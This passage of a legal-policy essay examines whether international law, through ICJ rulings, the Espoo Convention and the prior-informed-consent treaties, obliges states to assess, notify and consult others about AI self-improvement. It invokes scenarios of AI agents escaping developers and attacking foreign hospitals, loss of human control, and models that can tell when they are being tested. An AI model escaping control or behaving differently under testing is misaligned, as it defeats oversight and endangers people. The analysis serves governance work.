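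Article 11 would probably be the most useful to a country that has not been notified. Such a country can ask the state of origin to assess the activity and notify it, if it has reasonable grounds and documents them. Kenya, for example, could cite the attack on Hugging Face, METR's estimate of the acceleration and Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold. The United States would have to reply with documented reasons. If those reasons didn't satisfy Kenya, the two countries would have to consult, and during the talks Kenya could ask for precautions and, "where appropriate", a temporary suspension. Article 11 goes further than the Call for Control, whose signatories asked only that states meet.

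### The river cases and the climate opinion

How much of this is already binding custom? The best guide is what the International Court of Justice has said since 2001.

In Pulp Mills (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on a river the two countries share. The Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant environmental damage to another state. It added that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity could have a significant adverse effect across a border, though each state decides what the assessment contains. The Court also treated procedural and substantive duties as separate. It found that Uruguay had broken its treaty obligations to inform Argentina but had not unlawfully polluted the river, and it did not order Uruguay to close the mill. An exposed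 state can therefore win a claim over a failure to notify without proving harm, but it may get little more than a declaration that it was right.

In 2015 the Court decided two joined cases about Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan river and a road that Costa Rica built beside it. It extended the duty to assess beyond industry to any proposed activity that may have a significant adverse effect across a border. It held that a state must first find out whether there is a risk of significant harm. If there is, the state must carry out an assessment, and if the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the other state where this is necessary to work out preventive measures. The Court found Costa Rica in breach for skipping the assessment, even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had done significant harm.

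This sequence gives governments a reason not to look for risks, because a government that never looks never has to tell anyone. The Costa Rican ruling partly fixes the problem by making the failure to look a breach in itself. Other states therefore have a stronger legal basis for demanding that the United States assess the risk its AI poses to them than for demanding notice of its next training run.

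The Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is a better comparison than the river cases, which involve two neighbours and one project. A danger from AI self-improvement could reach every country and come from several competing companies. The opinion is not binding, but all fifteen judges agreed on it, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* describes it as having substantial legal and political weight. According to UNRIC's *Climate*, the customary duties in the opinion apply even to states outside the climate treaties.

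The judges rejected the argument that harm with many sources is nobody's responsibility. A state must consider how its activities add to those of others, even if no one can work out its exact share of the harm. AI is an easier case in this respect because every country emits greenhouse gases, while only a few, all of them publicly known, host developers that can automate their own research.

The International Court of Justice also held that a state must weigh the probability and severity of harm together, and take more care as either rises. Scientific uncertainty does not justify delay, and a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" fails in its duty of due diligence.

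The International Court of Justice was more cautious about warning and consulting, writing that due diligence "sometimes also implies" these duties. They arise when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and when notice and consultation are necessary to determine how to prevent it. For AI, a state of origin would have a weak argument that it needn't consult others because its own experts know what to do. An American developer can't tell which Kenyan hospitals run outdated software, let alone patch it.

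The opinion sets out a separate duty to cooperate. States don't have to conclude a treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action, and they can't present what they do as entirely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. If the same duty applied to AI, the United States could lawfully reject the institution that Finland and Norway proposed, but it would find it harder to defend rejecting every global arrangement.

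States owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant climate harm, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. A similar duty for AI would let a state such as Barbados complain without showing that it was in more danger than other states.

A state bringing such a claim would have trouble finding a court to hear it, though. Neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so neither has to answer a case of this kind unless it agrees to or a treaty gives the court jurisdiction. The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. It made the climate request on 29 March 2023, according to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, and the judges answered almost twenty-eight months later, which is a long time at the current pace of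 AI research.

### How far the rule stretches to AI

The 2001 articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The activity must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. A data centre is physical, but an escaped agent causes harm through instructions sent over a network. On a strict reading, the articles don't apply, even if the agent cuts the power to a hospital and patients die.

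A looser reading of the articles is possible. In the Commission's example of a stockpile of weapons, the articles cover the risk that the weapons might explode by accident because of what they are made of. They don't cover the risk that someone will use the weapons in war, because storing them doesn't in itself lead to an attack. Loss of control resembles the accidental explosion, since the danger comes from the system's own tendencies, while misuse resembles the attack, since somebody else has to decide to do harm. A shift of power is even further from what the articles cover, and Lac Lanoux already counts against a claim based on it.

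The International Law Commission adopted the limit to keep the subject manageable, mainly by excluding harm from monetary and economic policy. Albania's duty to warn ships didn't depend on any such test, so a state could lose under the articles and still have an argument under the older custom.

I think the environmental setting of the cases is the more serious obstacle. The International Court of Justice discusses assessment, notification and consultation in terms of harm to the environment. A lawyer for the United States would argue that states have accepted these procedures for rivers and the atmosphere, and that nobody has shown they accept them for computer networks. The Commission's definition of harm also covers people and property, but a customary rule requires evidence of what states do and what they believe the law requires, and there is little sign that states notify one another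 before developing risky software.

Foreseeability is a smaller problem. A state isn't liable for dangers nobody could have anticipated, but the test is what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so an activity can be risky even if the people in charge underestimate the risk. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic described the danger to the Security Council, so the American government would struggle to claim it had no way of knowing.

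A state couldn't rely much on the argument that private companies do the work, either. International law doesn't normally treat a company's acts as the state's own, but the duty here is the state's duty to regulate. Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* interprets the climate opinion this way, and the smelter in the Trail case was also private. The standard is due diligence, which means a state must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm but need not guarantee the result. If the United States regulated its developers well and their AI agents escaped anyway, it would not have breached its duty to prevent harm.

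The United States itself once argued that a government can't satisfy this standard just by enforcing its existing laws. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that raided American merchant ships for the Confederacy. Britain said afterwards that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States argued for diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject" and to the strength of the state concerned. The tribunal that heard the dispute leaned towards the American definition, and criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend inadequate laws. Kenya could make the same argument if the United States replied that its developers had broken no American law.

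If a company trained its models in a data centre abroad, the state where the data centre stands would be a state of origin, because the 2001 articles give priority to territory. But if the United States also had jurisdiction over the work, both states would have to comply, so moving the computers abroad would not necessarily free the United States from having to do so.

The disputed probabilities are harder to deal with. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that experts disagree about how likely catastrophic AI harm is, how it would happen and how quickly. The judges in the climate case could rely on decades of reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no comparable record, and a court would be reluctant to choose between experts who put the risk of disaster at 10% and those who put it near zero.

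A low probability of disastrous harm is enough to require a state to warn and consult others, but a probability merely above zero can't be enough, because almost any advanced research would then require notice to every country. Exposed states need evidence of a plausible way disaster could happen. The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence that it could happen through loss of control. It doesn't show that agents could do such damage on a scale that overwhelmed the defenders, and the disagreement is mostly about that.

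Tran also explains why waiting for proof is a poor alternative. Compensation laws are designed for harm that stays within one jurisdiction and has a traceable cause, but AI harm often crosses borders and is hard to trace. Even a small case, in which ChatGPT falsely linked an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal, raised questions about who was responsible and which country's law applied. After a global disaster, there might be no court able to hear a claim.

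### The argument from the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue, without relying on the environmental cases, that human rights law already obliges states to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. Under the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing action against serious and irreversible harm. The right to life also requires states to take active steps against threats to life. On this reasoning, a government can't wait for scientists to agree on the probability of extinction before it regulates.

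This argument has the advantage of not requiring physical consequences, such as a polluted river. The climate opinion also gives it some support, because the judges counted human rights treaties among the sources of states' obligations.

The precautionary principle is the weaker of its two foundations. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. The International Court of Justice gave it a more modest role, saying that it guides, "where applicable", how much care a state must take to prevent environmental harm. The judges cited the version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which calls for "cost-effective measures" and so allows the American objection about the cost of delay.

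A state's duty to protect life may also not extend to people in other countries. The main treaty on the right to life, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, obliges each state to protect people within its territory and jurisdiction. The United States has long denied that this covers people abroad, and China has never ratified the treaty. This limit matters for a catastrophe that mostly harms people in other countries, but hardly matters for extinction, which would also kill the people in the United States whom the American government clearly has a duty to protect.

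Even if the argument succeeds, it gives exposed states safer AI rather than a say. The United States could meet its obligation by passing a strict law without telling anyone abroad. Such a law might well protect Kenyans better than consultation would, but it would not satisfy a request from their government to be heard.

### Which duties exist today

For environmental harm, the main duties are settled. A state must take due care, assess any planned activity that may cause significant damage abroad, and notify and consult other states where that is needed to prevent the harm. If a data centre threatened to leak toxic coolant into a river on the Canadian border, nobody would seriously dispute that the United States had to notify and consult Canada. The duty to warn of a known and immediate danger is almost as well settled, whatever the technology. If the American government knew that escaped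 AI agents were attacking foreign hospitals and said nothing, it would be in much the same position as Albania in the Corfu Channel case.

General international law gives states no right to veto another state's activities. Lac Lanoux and the 2001 articles reject such a right, and no later ruling has accepted it. States also have no general right to another country's technical secrets or to protection from a rival's lead. The six-month wait appears only in the articles, and the Court has not recognized it as customary law.

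It is debatable whether international law obliges a state to assess AI self-improvement, and then to notify and consult other states before going ahead. The case for such a duty is good where the risk is loss of control, much weaker for misuse, and very poor for a shift of power. I expect a court to accept a duty to assess before it accepts a duty to notify, because an assessment requires little of the state and discloses nothing. Notification would be a bigger step, since judges would have to extend a rule made for rivers and the climate to computer networks, with little state practice to support them. States exposed to the risk can supply some of that practice. Kenya, for example, could start by making a documented request for an American assessment. Even a refusal would be useful evidence, more so if Washington gave legal reasons for it.

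## How would the Espoo Convention's procedure work for AI self-improvement?

Customary law leaves many practical questions open, such as how early a state must give notice, what it must send and who decides whether a risk is serious when states disagree. The Espoo Convention sets rules on these questions for projects like dams and nuclear power stations. Governments adopted it in Espoo, Finland, in 1991 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional body that also includes the United States and Canada. It took effect in 1997 and has 45 parties, counting the European Union, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context (Espoo Convention)*. No AI developer currently has to follow its procedure, but states have used it for almost thirty years, often in bitter disputes, so there is good evidence of which parts work.

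### From notice to final decision

The treaty text, *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (UNECE, 2017), covers a project only if a national authority has to decide whether to allow it, it is likely to cause significant harm in another member state, and it appears on a list of 22 entries. The list includes oil refineries, nuclear reactors, motorways, large dams and farms with more than 3,000 pigs. The states concerned can treat an unlisted project as if it were listed, but only if both sides agree.

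A project that qualifies goes through these steps:

- **Notification.** The state of origin notifies any member state that it thinks may be affected, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public. The notice describes the project and the decision to be made, and gives a deadline for replying. A state that misses the deadline or declines to take part loses its rights in the later steps.
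- **Assessment.** Before the authority decides, the state of origin must produce a document on the likely impact and how to reduce it. The document also covers reasonable alternatives, the methods and assumptions behind the predictions, and gaps in knowledge.
- **Public participation.** People in the exposed areas abroad can read the document and comment on it, with opportunities equivalent to those of the state of origin's own public.
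- **Consultation.** The governments discuss how to reduce the impact, and may discuss dropping the project altogether. They agree at the start how long the talks will last.
- **Decision.** The authority takes "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the talks, and the exposed state receives the decision with reasons. If important new information turns up before work begins, either side can ask for fresh talks on whether to revise the decision.
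- **Follow-up.** Either state can ask for monitoring once the project is under way, and the two then settle how much there will be. If the monitoring reveals significant harm, the state that finds it must tell the other immediately.

None of this gives the exposed state a veto. It can object at every step, but the state of origin can still approve the project unchanged, as long as it considers the objections and explains its decision.

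A state that receives no notice can ask for information about a listed project. If the two governments then disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can take the question to an inquiry commission of three experts. Each side appoints one, and those two choose a president who is not a national of either country. If a government refuses to appoint anyone, UNECE's executive secretary appoints its expert, so refusing can't block the inquiry. The commission has two months to report, extendable to four, and its opinion is advisory.

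A separate Implementation Committee examines whether states have complied. The Meeting of the Parties, where every member has a vote, decides whether to endorse the committee's findings. Neither body can halt a project. A dispute can go to the International Court of Justice or to compulsory arbitration only if both states have accepted that method in advance.

### The Bystroe Canal

In 2004 Ukraine opened a shipping canal through the Danube Delta, close to the Romanian border. Romania and the European Commission objected that the delta was a protected area and that Ukraine had not assessed the effects of shipping on it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine and Romania resolve 20-year dispute over Danube-Black Sea canal* (2023). An inquiry commission took up the question in January 2005 and concluded unanimously in the summer of 2006 that the canal would have "significant adverse transboundary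 effects". On 4 November that year a Ukrainian dredger resumed work, according to ICPDR's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006).

In May 2008 the member states found Ukraine in breach. They gave it until October to stop the works or receive a formal caution, according to Mediafax's *Espoo Convention*. Ukraine kept dredging and, according to the Council of Europe (2012), extended a dam at the canal's mouth to the length planned for the project's second phase. The Ukrainian environmental law group EPL noted that the caution was still in force in December 2020.

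Ukraine and Romania signed an agreement in November 2022 on how to apply the convention to shared projects. Romania consulted its public on Ukraine's new documents, according to the Implementation Committee's report (UNECE, 2023). In December 2023, Ukraine's environment minister announced that the dispute was over (Kyiv Independent, *Minister*, 2023). A joint commission will manage future cross-border assessments (EcoPolitic, *Ukraine and Romania settle environmental dispute over Danube-Black Sea canal*).

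Romania got a proper assessment and a permanent joint body nineteen years after the dredging began. The convention was probably not the only reason. By 2022 Ukraine was a candidate to join the European Union, where Romania has a vote on new members, and Romania's environment minister described the settlement as proof that Ukraine could meet European obligations.

### Hinkley Point C

Britain approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant in March 2013 without notifying its neighbours, because it thought significant harm abroad was unlikely. The dispute was over what "likely" means when an accident is very improbable but could spread radiation across several countries. Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, argued in *Hinkley Point C* that effects on Central Europe could not be ruled out, and that Britain should have assessed a worst-case release.

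After an Irish environmental group complained, the Implementation Committee found in 2016 that Britain had failed in its duty to discuss the effects of an accident with the people it might harm, according to Phoblacht's *Britain's failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016). In March 2017, the committee asked Britain to consider refraining from further work at Hinkley Point, according to the Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*.

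The member states met in Minsk in June 2017 but could not agree on this or any other compliance case, according to EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017). A month later, Britain denied any breach in a letter to Germany but offered it twelve weeks to comment on a plant Britain had approved four years earlier (BEIS, *Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations*, 2017). The member states adopted a decision against Britain in February 2019. It took a three-quarters vote, while most decisions at that meeting passed by consensus, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019).

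A committee under a different treaty, the Aarhus Convention on public participation, stated the principle most clearly. It held that authorities must consider how bad a nuclear accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small", as quoted in the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*.

Construction at Hinkley continued, but Britain, which had refused to notify any country about that plant, took a different approach to its next one, Sizewell C. It notified Ireland of its plans for the nuclear plant in July 2020, two years before approving it, and Ireland held a nationwide consultation, according to Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C* (2022). Britain did this even though it didn't expect the plant to harm Ireland and its own screening hadn't identified Ireland as a country to notify.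 The Planning Inspectorate's *Regulation 32 Transboundary Screening* (2021) lists only the Netherlands in the first round and no country in the next two.

### The Ostrovets nuclear plant

Belarus built a nuclear plant at Ostrovets, near the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. In June 2014 the Espoo Convention's member states found that Belarus had been in breach of the convention when construction began. They asked Belarus to take Lithuania's concerns into account and to seek an independent assessment from the International Atomic Energy Agency (Mitev 2014, *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*).

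In a February 2019 decision, the member states found that Belarus had given too little information to justify choosing Ostrovets as the site, although it had named other possible locations and its criteria for choosing between them, as Charter 97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP* reported. The Belarusian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) replied that the convention doesn't mention "sufficient" information and that nobody had explained what was missing. The ministry had a point about the wording, since the text calls only for a description of reasonable alternatives "where appropriate". But if a bare description were enough, a government could list alternatives it had never seriously considered.

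The member states repeated their finding in December 2023, when the plant was already running, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023). Belarusian officials have since raised the possibility of a third reactor, as Lithuania told other EU governments in *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets* (2026).

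Lithuania did benefit from the 2019 finding, which it used to defend its refusal to take the plant's electricity (Lithuania Tribune, *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity*, 2019). An exposed state can retaliate more credibly in its own market once an international body has found a breach. Still, Belarus had much less reason than Ukraine to want good relations with the European Union, and the repeated findings changed little at the plant.

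### Which states with AI developers are bound

Neither the United States nor China is a party to the Espoo Convention, according to the OECD NEA's list. The United States signed the convention in 1991 but never ratified it, so Canada, which is a party, can't use it to demand information about American AI.

China cannot yet apply to join the Espoo Convention because it is outside UNECE's region. An amendment adopted in 2001 would let any UN member apply, but only once every state that was then a party has accepted it. In June 2026 the European Union was still asking Britain and Armenia to do so, according to the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026). The delay also keeps out Kenya and Barbados. Britain has not ratified the amendment, even though its prime minister is now campaigning for international cooperation on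 AI.

Britain is bound by the Espoo Convention, and Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, has its headquarters in London, so a British case is the fairest test of the convention.

### A British plan to automate AI research

Suppose a developer in London plans to hand most of its AI research to a new model next spring, and Ireland fears the model could escape and attack Irish hospitals.

At present the procedure would not start, because the developer needs no licence to automate its research and the Convention's list contains nothing like AI. The list would cover a gas-fired power station at the developer's data centre if the station's heat output were at least 300 megawatts, enough for perhaps 120 to 180 megawatts of electricity. Britain might then have to tell Ireland about the power station's emissions, but not about the AI research it powered.

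If Parliament had made this kind of research subject to a licence, and Britain had agreed with Ireland to treat it as listed, the next question would be whether significant harm in Ireland was likely. The developer would say that its safeguards make an escape very unlikely. After Hinkley, that would be a weak reason for Britain not to notify Ireland, provided Ireland could describe a realistic way for the harm to happen. Ireland could start by citing the attack on Hugging Face.

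Britain would have to notify Ireland no later than it told its own public. This would be a big improvement on current practice, but a government that kept the plan secret from its own people would never reach that deadline. The convention partly closes this loophole by requiring public participation before the decision, so complete secrecy would breach it.

The assessment would be the most useful document Ireland received. Realistic alternatives to this plan would include letting people keep choosing the experiments, running fewer agents, and waiting until automated monitors miss fewer violations. After Ostrovets, the developer would be unwise to list these without explaining why it had rejected them. The developer would also have to state what it doesn't know, such as how far to trust safety tests when models can often tell they are being tested.

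Britain could ask Ireland for information in return, such as which hospitals run outdated software. Ireland would have to supply what it could reasonably obtain, but it might hesitate to give a private company a list of its weakest networks. Joint security tests would be better, and the convention encourages joint assessments.

The Irish public includes hospital IT managers and security researchers, who would know things that the developer doesn't, though most of the public would have little to add about how to train a model. Ireland could then use the consultation to propose extra safeguards, or to ask Britain to pay for monitoring their effects.

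Britain could still approve the plan over Irish objections, but it would have to give its reasons, so Ireland and other governments could judge how seriously it had taken those objections. The right to reopen the decision would be almost useless here, because it ends when work begins, and developers learn most about a model by using it.

Follow-up would therefore matter more for AI than for a canal or a power station. The London model might be replaced several times a year, each time by a more capable one. If monitoring showed that agents had escaped, Britain would have to tell Ireland at once instead of leaving the victim to discover it, as happened with Hugging Face. But this duty depends on monitoring that the two governments have agreed on, and Britain could insist on very little monitoring.

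Timing would be difficult at every stage. Sizewell C took two years from notification to approval, and an inquiry as slow as the one over Bystroe would end long after the developer had replaced the model under review.

### Harm to every country at once

The convention covers only harm that is "not exclusively of a global nature". The phrase presumably excludes problems like climate change, where one power station's emissions mix with everyone else's and nobody can trace a particular flood back to that station.

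An attack on Irish hospitals would not fall under this exclusion just because hospitals in fifty other countries were hit too. Each country would have its own identifiable damage, as it would after a nuclear accident. Permanent loss of human control over AI is a harder case, because the disaster would be much the same everywhere, with no distinct Irish share. A British lawyer could argue that this is exclusively global. On that reading, Ireland would have a right to hear about a threat to its hospitals but not about a threat to humanity. That result is absurd, but it may be what the exclusion's wording means.

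The exclusion might do only limited harm in practice. An assessment of how AI agents could escape, spread and attack hospitals would contain much of what a government needs to know about losing control of them altogether. It would not cover a shift of power between states, but that would fall outside the convention even without the exclusion. The treaty defines impact as an effect on the environment, including human health and safety, and counts social and economic effects only when they result from changes to the environment.

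That definition also leaves unclear whether the convention covers harm done through computer intrusions. The convention requires an activity to have a "physical origin" in another state, which a data centre would satisfy. Unlike the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, it doesn't expressly require the harm to be a physical consequence, and patients' deaths are clearly an effect on human health. But a sceptical government would reply that an environmental treaty covers health damage from radiation or smoke, and that nobody negotiating in 1991 had computer intrusions in mind.

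### No construction date, and no obvious list of neighbours

The convention applies to a "major change" in an existing activity. Unlike the construction of a power station, which has a clear start, the handover of AI research from people to machines can happen gradually. It did at Anthropic during 2026, and there was no single day when the change became major.

The treatment of old nuclear reactors suggests a solution. In June 2023 the French regulator extended the operating life of the Tricastin-1 reactor without a cross-border assessment. The Implementation Committee found France in breach in November 2025, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025), and the finding was due to go to the Meeting of the Parties in December 2026. The reactor had been running for decades, but the regulator's decision to let it continue required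 a new assessment. A licence for automated research could likewise expire every six months, or when a model crossed a capability threshold, and each renewal would need a new assessment.

Every country may count as exposed, but this is less of a problem than it seems. The state of origin normally decides whom to notify, and this discretion caused the trouble over Hinkley. If everyone is exposed, the state has no such decision to make, and sending the same notice to 43 other member states takes little more work than sending it to one. States that don't reply drop out of the procedure. Consulting the rest separately would be slow, but they could meet together, since the convention already allows governments to consult through a joint body.

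### What to use and what to copy

The convention could support a bilateral arrangement without being amended. Britain and Ireland could agree to treat automated AI research as a listed activity, or sign a separate agreement with stricter rules, much as Ukraine and Romania did for their shared rivers. Either would give Ireland rights against a developer in London but not one in San Francisco.

Adding AI to the list for everyone would be far slower. An amendment would need consensus or, failing that, a three-quarters vote. Three-quarters of the member states would then have to ratify it, and it would bind only those that accepted it. The 2001 amendment on new members shows that this can take a long time. There is also little sign that member states are interested. They have discussed AI, but as a tool for carrying out environmental assessments, and in June 2026 the European Union had reservations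 about setting up an official task force even for that use.

A new treaty could copy much of the procedure almost word for word. The rules on what an assessment must contain would transfer well, particularly the duty to set out alternatives and admit uncertainty. So would the rule that the foreign public gets the same chance to comment as the domestic public. The inquiry commission is also worth copying because a reluctant government can't block it by refusing to appoint an expert. For AI, the commission would need a standing group of experts with access to the models, since its two-month deadline is too short to recruit people and negotiate that access.

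Drafters of an AI treaty would have to replace the parts of the convention that determine when its procedure applies. They would have to name AI self-improvement, tie the duty to a capability threshold rather than a construction date, and stop excluding harm that is exclusively global. They should also require notice and monitoring by fixed dates, because too much under the convention depends on what the state of origin will accept. The treaty would also have to include the United States and China, or it would miss most of the research it was meant to cover.

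The exception for secrecy would need particular care. The convention lets countries apply their own laws protecting information for reasons of commercial secrecy or national security, and its wording does not exempt whole projects. But when the Implementation Committee examined Poland's barrier through the Białowieża Forest on the Belarus border, the European Union backed Poland, arguing that the exception covers such border defences. If governments can claim the exception for a border barrier, the United States would certainly claim it for its most advanced AI.

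## Do the prior informed consent treaties offer a model for asking consent?

Under the Espoo Convention, Ireland could object to a British plan but could not refuse it. Three treaties on dangerous goods do let states refuse imports. The Basel Convention covers hazardous waste, the Rotterdam Convention covers hazardous chemicals and pesticides, and the Cartagena Protocol covers living modified organisms, such as crops or insects with new combinations of genes created through biotechnology. All three rely on prior informed consent, which means that a dangerous item may enter a country only after that country has been told about it and has agreed. China has joined all three treaties, and the United States has joined none of them.

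### How a country gives or refuses consent

The procedures differ most in who asks and in what happens if nobody answers.

| | Basel | Rotterdam | Cartagena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The exporting state, or the exporter through it | The treaty's secretariat, which asks every member about each listed chemical | The exporting state, or the exporter |
| What the importing country learns | Details of the shipment and its effects on health and the environment | The chemical's hazards and uses, and why other states restricted it | What the organism is and what risks it carries |
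| Time to reply | No limit | Nine months | 90 days to acknowledge the notice, and 270 days from receiving it to decide |
| If it doesn't reply | The shipment can't start | Exporters can't send the chemical for a year, unless the country already uses it or agrees separately | The exporter can't assume consent |

Basel sets the strictest conditions. The current text, in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2025), requires the importing country's written consent and proof of a contract for handling the waste safely. Member states can also refuse to let the waste pass through their territory. One notice can cover a series of identical shipments for up to a year. If an exporter obtained consent by fraud, its government must make sure the waste comes back within 30 days, where practicable.

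Even if the importing country consents, the exporting state must stop a shipment if it has reason to believe the waste will be handled unsafely. An amendment in force since 2019 bars members of the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from sending hazardous waste to countries outside those groups, even willing ones. A government short of money may agree to things that harm its people, and the same could happen if an AI company offered a poor country a data centre.

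Rotterdam's consent procedure applies to a list of chemicals. When states in two different regions have banned or severely restricted a chemical, a committee of experts reviews their reasons and can recommend listing it. If the members agree to list it, each decides whether to allow future imports. According to FAO's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (2005), a country that refuses a chemical must also stop importing it from anywhere else and stop making it for domestic use. A similar rule for AI would keep China from refusing American models as too dangerous while Chinese companies sold equivalent ones at home.

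A weaker duty can apply to unlisted chemicals. A state that has banned or severely restricted a chemical at home but still exports it must notify the importing country before the first shipment and again each year. This duty doesn't require other members' agreement, so none of them can block it.

Cartagena's consent procedure applies to organisms intended for release into the importing country's environment, such as seeds for planting. The importing country can make the exporter carry out the risk assessment and pay for it, according to Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000). A similar rule for AI would be valuable to a country without an AI testing institute. The importing country can also refuse an organism when scientists don't know how much harm it might do. Exporters can keep commercial information confidential,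 but not a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment or any emergency plans.

### Warning after an escape

Cartagena gives its members a separate duty when organisms cross a border by accident. As soon as a member knows of a release that may spread abroad and is likely to do significant harm there, it must notify the countries at risk, including those outside the treaty. The notice should describe the organism, when and how it was released, the possible effects and ways of limiting them. The member must also consult those countries immediately so that they can respond. Each member names a contact point in advance to receive these warnings.

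This duty could apply to AI with few changes. If AI agents escaped from a developer's systems, other governments would need to know what the agents could do, when they got out and how to stop them. But the duty begins only when a government knows of the release, so an AI version would also have to require developers to watch for escapes and report them to their own government by a fixed deadline.

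### How well countries reply

Most of Rotterdam's 167 members have not answered all the questions put to them. In June, the BRS Conventions Secretariat (2026), which runs the Basel and Rotterdam conventions, reported that 58 members had replied on all 55 chemicals for which answers were due by July 2024. Of the other 109, ten had never replied about any chemical. For the two pesticides that members listed in 2025, the secretariat had received only 12 and 10 replies a month before the deadline.

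If a government doesn't reply about a chemical that is new to the country, the treaty blocks the export for a year, so the missing reply does little harm. If the country already uses the chemical, trade continues. The treaty therefore gives the least protection to the countries that need it most, because a government with too few staff to reply probably also has too few to inspect imports.

Basel has the opposite problem, because silence always blocks a shipment and the importing country can take as long as it likes to reply. Members started work in 2022 on making the procedure more efficient. In 2025 Russia proposed a 90-day limit on replies, but members put off the decision to their next meeting, according to *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks. They also let the compliance committee recommend that members stop exporting waste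 to a country if there is credible information that it would be mismanaged. An earlier version had allowed punitive measures against countries that had failed to submit reports for more than five years, but members softened it after Latin American, African and Arab governments objected.

Consent can still be useful despite these gaps, but they make it important to specify what happens when a country doesn't reply. If the export can go ahead anyway, consent can become a formality for countries that lack experts. If it can't, a country can lose a useful product because nobody dealt with the paperwork. That is tolerable when only the country that fails to reply goes without the product. But if an AI developer needed consent from every exposed state before starting research, one understaffed ministry could hold up the work for everyone.

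### The chrysotile deadlock

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a mineral used in building materials. The World Health Organization says it causes several cancers and wants it banned everywhere. Members of the Rotterdam Convention agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria for their list. They still haven't listed it, because listing requires consensus and a few states object every time.

The objectors have changed over the years:

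- In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011).
- In 2013 Canada was no longer among them, but Russia, India and Zimbabwe were, according to The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos*.
- In 2015 the group was down to Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe, as Larson (2015), in *Russia helps block export restriction on asbestos*, reported.
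- In 2017 India and Syria joined those four, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*.
- In 2023 Pakistan objected and Syria was not on the list given by Kazan-Allen, in *UN Convention Defiled*, who campaigns against asbestos.
- In May 2025 Belarus, which had only just joined the treaty, objected alongside Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, India and Zimbabwe, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the Triple Conference of the Parties* (2025).

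Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan appear every time. Members will try again in April 2027.

The objectors in 2025 said that there was too little evidence of harm to health and that chrysotile mattered to their economies. The Council of the European Union replied that these arguments don't fit the treaty's criteria. Listing wouldn't ban chrysotile, since each country would still decide whether to import it. But exporters have a commercial reason to resist even a warning. Argentina and other countries similarly complain that private bodies that certify farm produce treat the listing of a pesticide as a ban.

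In 2023 reformers proposed a second list for chemicals that had failed to win consensus. Only states that joined the new arrangement would have had to follow it, and they could have added chemicals by vote, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* explains. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. Oddly, the treaty lets members amend its main text by a three-quarters vote but requires every member to agree before a chemical is added. In 2025 Kazakhstan suggested letting members drop any item left unresolved after three meetings, but withdrew the idea after a debate.

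Despite the deadlock, a country can still ban chrysotile under its own law, but it loses the official warning and the duty on exporting governments to enforce its answer. An AI treaty that required consensus to list a dangerous capability would have the same weakness, because the states creating the risk, such as the United States or China, could keep their own models off the list. It would be better to let an expert panel or a large majority decide which capabilities trigger the procedure, though a state that expected to lose those votes might never join.

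### Consent to entry and consent to production

None of these treaties lets a country forbid production abroad. If every other state refused chrysotile, Kazakhstan could still mine it. Kenya can keep a foreign laboratory's modified seeds out of its fields, but can't stop the laboratory from making them. Basel comes closest to regulating production, because each member must minimize the hazardous waste it generates, taking into account its own social and economic circumstances. But no member needs another country's permission to run a factory that produces waste.

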